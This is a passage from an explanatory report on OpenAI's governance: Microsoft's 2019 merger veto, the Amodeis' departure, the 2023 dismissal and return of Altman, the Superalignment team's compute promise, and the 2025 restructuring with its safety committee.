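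According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, described by GeekWire, Microsoft also gained approval rights over "Major Decisions", a term the public announcements left out. These decisions included changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. They needed the consent of investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it had a veto without a board seat. If $1 billion was 85% of the total, the other investors together had put in about $176 million. Microsoft's approval right mattered again when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

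Microsoft could ask for more in return than in 2016 because OpenAI now needed much more money and had fewer places to get it. Nadella testified in May 2026 that nobody else had been willing to fund the lab, GeekWire reported from the trial. That may be an overstatement, because Altman was considering offers from four or five large companies in March 2018, according to an email from Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's link to OpenAI. Nadella also had a reason to stress the risk Microsoft took, since he was defending the company against Musk's claims.

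Microsoft needed OpenAI too. Its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote in June 2019 that he had become "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in training models. But the relationship looked quite unequal by February 2021, when the two companies were negotiating a further investment of up to $2 billion. Altman, who had balked at a marketing clause in 2016, now told Microsoft's executives that he was happy to move significantly from the proposed terms and that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

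### The departure of Anthropic's founders

Microsoft's veto over mergers conflicted with one of OpenAI's safety commitments. OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The capped-profit announcement repeated that OpenAI was willing to merge with such a project, even if OpenAI's investors got nothing.

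Dario Amodei, who led research with Sutskever, wanted to protect this "merge-and-assist" promise. According to Farrow and Marantz, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the Microsoft negotiations, with keeping the promise at the top, and Altman agreed. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block mergers. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Amodei says he read the provision aloud and Altman still denied it existed, until a colleague confirmed it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

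The June 2019 memo supports Amodei's account of the contract, but not his account of the conversation. It is less clear how much the veto limited OpenAI. OpenAI could still have stopped competing and lent its researchers to a rival without merging, although Microsoft would probably have objected to that too.

Amodei stayed another year and a half and helped build GPT-3, the language model behind OpenAI's first commercial product. His exit became public in December 2020, when OpenAI (2020) announced that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The statement quoted Amodei's farewell to staff, in which he thanked Altman and said that they shared the goal of safe AGI. It did not mention Microsoft or a disagreement about safety. The project became Anthropic, founded by seven former OpenAI leaders, according to Fortune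 (2026).

Amodei's private notes, which Farrow and Marantz quoted in 2026, are much harsher. "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," he wrote. The notes also describe a meeting at which Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, of plotting a coup. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". People rarely attack an employer as they leave, so a polite farewell is weak evidence that they left on good terms, but the notes give only Amodei's side.

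In 2020, Altman said OpenAI's focus on safety research had "never been stronger". Mira Murati, who had led the launch of the commercial product, took charge of research, product and partnerships, with safety as a key part of the job. OpenAI presented this as better integration. It also put research under an executive responsible for products and partners. By the signs of internal power set out earlier, that is a worse reporting line for anyone who wants to delay a launch.

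### Capital or a contest among founders?

There is strong evidence that expected capital needs drove the change of legal form, because people who later became enemies agreed on this before a lawsuit could influence what they said. Sutskever made the case in 2017, and Musk was calling for billions a year in 2018. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that a for-profit was the only way to raise the money, but this adds little to the earlier evidence. The need for capital didn't determine which form OpenAI would take. Ownership by Tesla, control by Musk and a coin offering were all possible solutions, and the founders' distrust of one another did much to rule them out.

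The evidence that safety staff lost power is weaker. Most of the fights of 2017 and 2018 were between founders, all of whom could claim to be protecting the world from someone else's AGI. Ordinary employees objected to two plans for raising money, and the lab dropped both, but neither plan had a large investor ready to pay. In the dispute over the merger veto, Microsoft had $1 billion to offer, and Amodei's objection, which concerned a specific safety promise, failed. The hypothesis predicts this result, but it is only one case, and Amodei was more a research leader who cared about safety than a member of the safety staff in the narrow sense.

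In his notes, he also blames Altman personally. A different chief executive might have told Amodei about the clause sooner or bargained harder over it. But investors commonly ask for a say over mergers, and Microsoft would probably have asked anyone for one. The need for capital therefore seems to explain the clause better than Altman's conduct does, though his conduct seems to explain much of the anger about it. Neither explanation shows that the need for money caused the departure 18 months later. Anthropic's founders later raised enormous sums, so they can't have objected to outside capital as such.

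### The 2026 verdict

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, found unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, so his lawsuit produced no ruling on whether its founders had betrayed the nonprofit. He had claimed that they breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft helped with the breach. The jury heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for less than two hours. The time limit was three years, and the jurors found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

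The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" because there was enough evidence to support the finding, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises or whether it had needed a for-profit to survive. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not reach the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival.

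## OpenAI, November 2023: the board dismisses the chief executive and reverses itself

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were giving up their seats. The directors had legal control throughout, but OpenAI's funding came from Microsoft and other investors.

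### What the board could do, and did

The nonprofit controlled the company that sold ChatGPT, so its directors could dismiss that company's chief executive. Under the bylaws, a majority of them could also remove a fellow director without warning or a formal meeting. OpenAI (2023) noted in its announcement of the dismissal that the independent directors held no equity.

Few people dispute that the board had the right to dismiss the chief executive. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI, found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify in the 2026 trial, said a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission.

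The majority against Altman was new. Three directors had left in 2023, leaving Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independents: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who works on catastrophic risks from AI at Georgetown University. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

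The four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, removed him from the board, and removed Brockman as chairman. They made Murati, by then chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, who held the post for two days.

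### Where the pressure came from

OpenAI's employees were about to get a chance to sell some of their shares. Because OpenAI was private, they could sell only when the company arranged a sale. In October, Fortune (2023) reported talks about a sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. HRKatha puts the company's value in April at about $28 billion. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had committed to buy up to $1 billion of shares, according to Ben's Bites' *Open AI share sale will continue*.

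The dismissal put the sale in doubt. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected it to fail or go ahead at a lower price, according to The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. By Saturday night the sale seemed safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back.

Investors led by Microsoft were also pushing for Altman's return and a new board (Fortune, 2023). They reportedly drew up a list of possible directors that included Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chairman of OpenAI's board. They could not vote to appoint him, but OpenAI would need their money again. Microsoft alone had agreed to provide $13 billion, according to Gulf News.

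On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to run a new AI research team. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports Toner's testimony that Microsoft was also willing to hire any other OpenAI employee. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's compute, and its $10 billion investment earlier in 2023 had given it greater rights to some of the lab's intellectual property. If the staff had moved, Microsoft could probably have continued much of OpenAI's work without OpenAI's board.

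The same day, 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023).

The directors could still have used their legal control to refuse to reinstate Altman and let the company collapse, but they couldn't make anyone work there. At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

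### Why the employees sided with Altman

An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the October price would have had much less at the price from April:

$1 million × (28 ÷ 86) ≈ $326,000

If the sale had collapsed, that employee might not have been able to sell at any price. An even split of $1 billion among 770 employees would be about $1.3 million each, though this overstates what current staff could have received because former employees and other shareholders were also selling. Several of the people whose future work the buyers were paying for had just resigned. Anyone hoping to sell therefore had a strong reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of his honesty.

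For OpenAI's employees, leaving for Microsoft would have been a poor substitute for the share sale. But if most of the staff left, the shares of those who stayed would have lost much of their value anyway, so each employee had more reason to leave as others threatened to. Altman's return was the best financial outcome for almost all of them.

Some of those who signed gave other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to a trial report that Sarkari Forms reposted. Murati wanted Altman to stay because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", she said in testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation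 if they didn't support Altman.

Sutskever also says he signed to save the company, and he testified that he wasn't worried about losing his equity that weekend. That equity was worth around $7 billion by May 2026, according to CTech. The three independent directors, who had no equity, did not sign. This pattern is consistent with a financial motive, but Sutskever was also the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI every day and would have watched his colleagues leave.

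Because 97% of the staff signed, it is hard to tell how much the money mattered. There are too few non-signers to show whether employees with fewer shares were less likely to sign.

### Whether safety was at issue

The board said publicly, without giving examples, that it had dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work.

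WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the board's statement had accurately described its reasons for dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

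The directors' sworn accounts are more closely tied to safety. Toner testified that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. Several of her examples involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed potentially risky models before release. Microsoft had released an early version of GPT-4 without the panel's approval. McCauley learned of this from an employee after Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it, according to the Farrow and Marantz investigation that Mowshowitz quotes. In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without the panel's review, and Toner testified that Altman told the board the model didn't need one.

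Murati reportedly testified that Altman once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the panel (Futurism's *Under Oath*). Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

In a 52-page memo to the independent directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also concluded that Altman's behaviour did not create the conditions for building a safe AGI. But his evidence on the safety reviews was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever hadn't asked the executive whose advice Altman had supposedly misreported. Under oath, he said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel.

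Some of Sutskever's complaints were about management, such as Altman telling him and another senior researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. Altman had also objected to a paper Toner co-wrote in October that discussed criticism of OpenAI's safety record. Sutskever, too, thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board.

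The accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", according to Fortune, and no director is on record as saying that the board dismissed Altman because a particular product was too dangerous to sell. But Toner and McCauley did say that they could no longer rely on what he told them, some of which concerned safety checks. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority over safety but not real authority, because it depended on Altman for the necessary information. WilmerHale's finding may be correct if "product safety" means a specific dangerous product, but it is misleading if it suggests that safety had nothing to do with the loss of trust.

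The review is also hard to check, because OpenAI published only a summary (OODA Loop, 2024). Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, who had both joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, oversaw the review (OpenAI, 2023). Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". Mowshowitz's description of the investigation as "mostly fake" may go too far, since its published findings support the old board on several points, including the accuracy of its public statement.

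### Money or a badly handled dismissal?

The directors may have lost mainly because they explained themselves badly and had no successor ready. Murati, their first choice as interim chief executive, had supplied much of the material against Altman, but she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Shear, their second choice, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Two other technology executives reportedly turned the job down.

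The board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that, on a call that weekend, Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. In 2019 Microsoft had obtained the right to approve mergers, so it would probably have had a say as well.

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or advance warning to important stakeholders. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". Although he had been thinking about the dismissal for a year, he misjudged how the employees would react, expecting them not to "feel strongly either way".

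Some of this secrecy was a response to Altman's power. Sutskever testified that he kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions with the independent directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear". If the board had consulted Microsoft and the senior staff first, it might have had a successor ready, or it might never have reached a vote.

A better explanation might not have persuaded the staff either. Farrow and Marantz found many incidents in Sutskever's memos that people might dismiss individually, but no single decisive piece of evidence. It would have been hard to convince 770 people over a weekend that these incidents justified risking the company and their share sale. But the directors barely tried, so nobody knows how many employees they could have persuaded.

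The threatened sale, the investors' campaign and Microsoft's job offer favour the financial explanation. The job offer matters most because it gave the staff somewhere to go together, with enough compute to continue their work. Very few companies could have made such an offer, and Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor. Without the offer, the directors might have had weeks to explain themselves and find a chief executive.

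The board probably lost its employees' confidence so quickly because it had prepared poorly, and Microsoft's money left it no time to win that confidence back. There is fairly strong evidence that investors could defeat a board they had no right to elect, at least when the staff agreed with them. The evidence that executives gained power over researchers is much weaker, because senior researchers resigned in support of Altman and almost all the others signed the letter. Employees had also stopped a fundraising plan in OpenAI's early years by threatening to leave, when they had no valuable shares to protect.

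Safety staff lost a board that was willing to act on doubts about the chief executive, but the dispute did not set them against a product launch either. Campbell, whose job was safety, backed Altman's return, and the directors were not trying to delay anything.

### The board afterwards

The new board consisted of Taylor (chairman), Summers and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first. The share sale went through in February 2024 at the original $86 billion valuation.

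In March 2024, after the review, Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI also appointed three new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI emphasised their experience of running global organisations and dealing with regulators. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which could help safety staff report problems without going through Altman.

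Toner and Sutskever, the two directors most closely involved in AI safety, had left the board. Toner worked on catastrophic risk, and Sutskever co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems. None of the seven directors in March 2024 had made a career in AI safety. Campbell testified that she worried at the time because the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

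## OpenAI, 2023 and 2024: the safety team promised a fifth of the compute

On 5 July 2023, four months before its board dismissed Altman, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two promised that the company would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem "over the next four years".

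Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, however much it bought later. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and reported a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured "over the next four years", which many readers would take to mean a fifth of everything it was going to buy.

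### What a fifth of a past total is worth

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing capacity by July 2023, and could use all 100 in the first year. The promise is then worth 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spreads them evenly. Assume also that the capacity OpenAI can use triples each year. In year n, the team's share is

5 ÷ (100 × 3ⁿ⁻¹).

The last column of the table shows a more generous reading, in which OpenAI sets aside 20 units every year.

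| Year from July 2023 | Total capacity | Share if the team gets 5 units a year | Share if it gets 20 units a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 300 | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 0.56% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.19% | 0.74% |
| All four | 4,000 | 0.5% | 2% |

The assumption that capacity triples each year is probably not exaggerated. Epoch AI estimated about fourfold annual growth for 2024 and 2025, and at that rate 5 units would be less than 0.1% of capacity in the fourth year. But the example may understate the team's share. If "secured" included machines that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, 100 units would be more than one year's supply, and the team's share would start higher, though it would still shrink.

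OpenAI never told the team which interpretation was right. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said the promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The last version would have been the easiest for OpenAI to meet, because the 14 to 17 units owed in the fourth year would have been only 0.5% to 0.6% of that year's capacity in the example.

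Had OpenAI promised a fifth of all its compute, the promise would have cost $10 billion in 2026 alone, based on the $50 billion that Brockman expected the company to spend on compute that year.

### What the team received

Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the team, which still had about 25 members, and folded it into the company's wider research. This was ten months into the team's planned four years.

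About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. These people said the company's leaders routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

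Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped coming to work. He had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win an argument about compute. Another source disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

Kahn's sources were all anonymous, so it is hard to judge whether any of them had a grudge. They had reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which it could take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing the paperwork. While the provision was in force, it probably kept some complaints from reaching the press.

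Farrow and Marantz later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Whether that broke OpenAI's promise depends on which total the percentage refers to. If it is the July 2023 total, the team got less than half of the 5 units a year in the example. But 1% to 2% of a total that had since tripled would be 3 to 6 units, about what an even spread required. OpenAI may therefore have kept to a narrow reading of its promise while the team reasonably believed the company was breaking it.

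### OpenAI's account of the promise

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Altman and Brockman replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him and wrote that "we need to keep elevating our safety work". They also described a shift in emphasis from theories about how to make much more powerful models safe to testing the models OpenAI was developing.

In a letter of 22 July, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. According to NDTV, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep the promise. He gave no percentage. Altman then wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

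The original announcement gives this some support, since Leike and Sutskever wrote that they expected many teams to contribute. But they promised the compute for one problem, aligning superintelligence, and described safety work on current products such as ChatGPT as additional. If work on ChatGPT now counts towards the 20%, OpenAI can meet much of its promise with work it would have to do anyway to keep its customers. That may reduce the burden of the promise more than the shrinking share does.

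To check whether OpenAI has kept its promise, an outsider would need to know how much compute the company had secured in July 2023, how much safety work has used since, and which work counts. OpenAI's February 2025 update on its safety commitments (OpenAI, 2025) described risk assessments with the outside testing groups METR and Apollo Research, rewards for people who find security flaws, and early access to a new model for safety researchers. This list shows that people are doing safety work, but the share of compute they use can't be calculated from it. OpenAI also technically still has time, because the four years end in July 2027.

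### Who divides the compute

Labs need compute to serve customers, train new models and run research experiments. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained how he allocates compute for research. Every month or two, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet and allocate compute accordingly. Researchers try to make "backroom deals" for chips. Chen said the hardest decisions are those where he has to tell people that OpenAI can't fund their project for now. He also said OpenAI puts more compute into exploratory research than into training the resulting models.

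But Chen and Pachocki can divide only the compute that OpenAI gives to research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reported that Brockman has said demand for products such as image generation makes it hard for the company to invest in research. The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* reported that he now runs both the product teams and the construction of new computing infrastructure. A safety team at OpenAI therefore depends on research getting enough compute in competition with products, and then on its project ranking high enough among the 300.

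Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, spends 30% to 40% of his time on compute, he said in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*. The company has held daily meetings to divide compute among model development, internal use and customers, according to Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026). Each team explains what it would do with more compute, and they discuss the likely return on investment. Rao said that Anthropic could earn billions of dollars by selling the compute its employees use, but that it takes a longer-term view.

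Rao also described a minimum for model development, which Anthropic keeps to even when that makes it harder to serve customers. This is some evidence that the people who sell products don't always win. But his reason was commercial, because he thinks better models earn very high returns, especially from business customers. The minimum wouldn't necessarily help safety researchers, who could still lose out to colleagues working on the next model.

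Even so, Anthropic's arrangement is sturdier than Superalignment's was. Anthropic's minimum applies to compute the company is dividing now, and the finance chief wants to keep it because he expects it to pay. The Superalignment team was promised a percentage of a past compute total, with no agreed way to calculate it, and after November 2023 the team had no senior leader to argue its case.

### The AGI Readiness team

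In October 2024 OpenAI closed another safety team, AGI Readiness, which advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for very powerful AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced the closure along with his own resignation. Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns* (2024) lists his four main reasons for leaving: staying meant giving up too many other opportunities, he thought his research would have more impact elsewhere, he wanted to be less biased, and he had done what he came to do. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* notes that he also wanted more freedom to publish.

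Leike had described a losing fight over resources. Brundage's reasons for leaving were mostly about what he could do better outside OpenAI, and only his wish to publish more freely suggests that his power inside was limited. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he also said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. His resignation is therefore weak evidence that safety staff were losing disputes.

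The closure of his team is better evidence. OpenAI could have appointed a new head, but it moved the economists under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, as Quartz reported, and sent the others to various teams. Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, testified in 2026 that she could have applied for other jobs at OpenAI but left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She said OpenAI would have difficulty achieving its mission without that kind of work, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

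Under cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, such as Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Most of OpenAI's founders had concluded in 2017 that the mission did need it. If they were right, raising money serves the mission, and an executive who gives chips to paying customers can sincerely claim to be serving it too.

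### Scarce chips and low priority

OpenAI was certainly short of compute, and Chen's account suggests that it turned down many good projects. In some of the cases where it refused Superalignment's requests, it may have treated the team no worse than others. The best test would be to compare how often OpenAI refused flex requests from Superalignment and from other research teams in the same quarters, but only OpenAI has those records.

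A shortage explains why some team had to go without, but not why it was this one. The safety team reportedly got the oldest machines, even though OpenAI had made a public promise to it and to no other team, which one would expect to make it among the last to lose out. This resembles the University of Minnesota in its lean years, when workload counted for less.

AGI Readiness is a useful comparison because research on policy and economics needs very little compute, so a shortage of chips alone wouldn't have kept OpenAI from retaining the team. The comparison is imperfect because a team often breaks up when its head leaves, and OpenAI may have thought the members would be more useful elsewhere.

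A more charitable explanation is that Altman and Brockman, who said they preferred testing current models, thought Superalignment's research was too speculative to deserve a fifth of the compute. But then the staff who tested current models should have been well resourced, and they seem to have been short of time. Sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which it launched in the week that Leike resigned. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff who worked on AGI safety had left by August 2024. That would be a high rate for almost any employer, though it is hard to say how unusual it was without the figure for other researchers.

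The team's low priority therefore seems to explain more than the shortage of chips does, although the team might never have noticed its low priority if OpenAI had had chips to spare. The link to capital is less direct. The executives named by Kahn's sources ran research and technology, and there is no sign that an investor or the finance department asked them to turn the team down. The case is fairly good evidence that safety staff lost ground to other parts of the company, but whether they lost it to commercial leaders depends on where the chips went. Leike blamed products, but if most of the chips went to other researchers' experiments, then safety staff lost out to those researchers, and OpenAI's need for money mattered mainly because it made the next model so urgent.

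## OpenAI, 2025 and 2026: restructured ownership and reorganised safety teams

When OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, it was preparing to abandon the capped-profit structure it had used since 2019. In December it proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The new company would run the business on its own. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

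The proposal was mostly about money. According to Fortune (2025), a public benefit corporation could issue ordinary shares and might give shareholders more say, and people saw both changes as critical for OpenAI to keep raising billions of dollars. The main obstacle was Microsoft, which had had the right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure since 2019. Its negotiations with OpenAI took nearly a year.

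OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Both supervise charities, and Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After she and Rob Bonta of California intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It made 20 commitments to the two states and completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

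Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, compared the old structure, the first proposal and the outcome in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025):

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and can block safety decisions |
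| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | In safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares later |

Investors gained a good deal compared with 2019, but much less than OpenAI had first proposed. State officials who could take OpenAI to court limited those gains, and safety staff had no comparable power over the deal.

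### Shares, directors and the mission-only rule

When the deal closed, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the company. Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at $500 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the round cut the Foundation's stake to

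26% × (852 − 122) ÷ 852 ≈ 22%.

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, rather than from that percentage. The holder of Class N alone appoints the company's directors. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

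The Foundation can also remove directors, but it shares that power. Two-thirds of the shareholders' votes can remove a director too, although the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation's 26% counts in such a vote and the Foundation opposes the removal, the share of the remaining votes needed is

66.7% ÷ (100% − 26%) ≈ 90%.

Shareholders would rarely reach that figure, and if they did, the Foundation would choose the replacement. The power to remove directors is therefore probably more useful to investors as a warning than as a way to take over the board.

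The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may weigh stockholders' interests against the mission. If OpenAI's testers ask for two more months and the delay would cost $1 billion in sales, the directors may not take the lost sales into account.

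That depends on everyone agreeing that the decision is about safety, and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets the term. A launch date might count as a safety decision, but a contract for a new data centre probably wouldn't, even if the payments later make it harder to postpone a launch. A director who wants to consider the money can argue that the decision is commercial.

Almost all the directors serve on both boards. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance", but it means the same people must weigh shareholders' interests in some decisions and ignore them in others.

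The Foundation is a large shareholder. If a blocked launch reduced OpenAI's share price by a fifth, the Foundation's original stake would lose $26 billion in value. That is slightly more than the $25 billion that the board's chairman, Bret Taylor, committed to health research and protection against AI risks in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed.

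### How the Safety and Security Committee can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. Below it, OpenAI's staff test models under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether a model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds and whether the safeguards are good enough.

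The committee can then demand further safeguards or overrule a decision to release the model, even if the model has passed all of OpenAI's own tests. It has "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and OpenAI promised California that a contract between the nonprofit and the company would guarantee that right. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

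Few labs have put anything so definite in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and that independent oversight was largely absent.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that OpenAI's committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

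The informal delays may be more revealing. If a release waits while the committee asks for data, the company bears the burden of proof, which gives even a committee with few resources some influence. But Kolter's evidence does not include which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or how badly anyone wanted to launch. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked for little.

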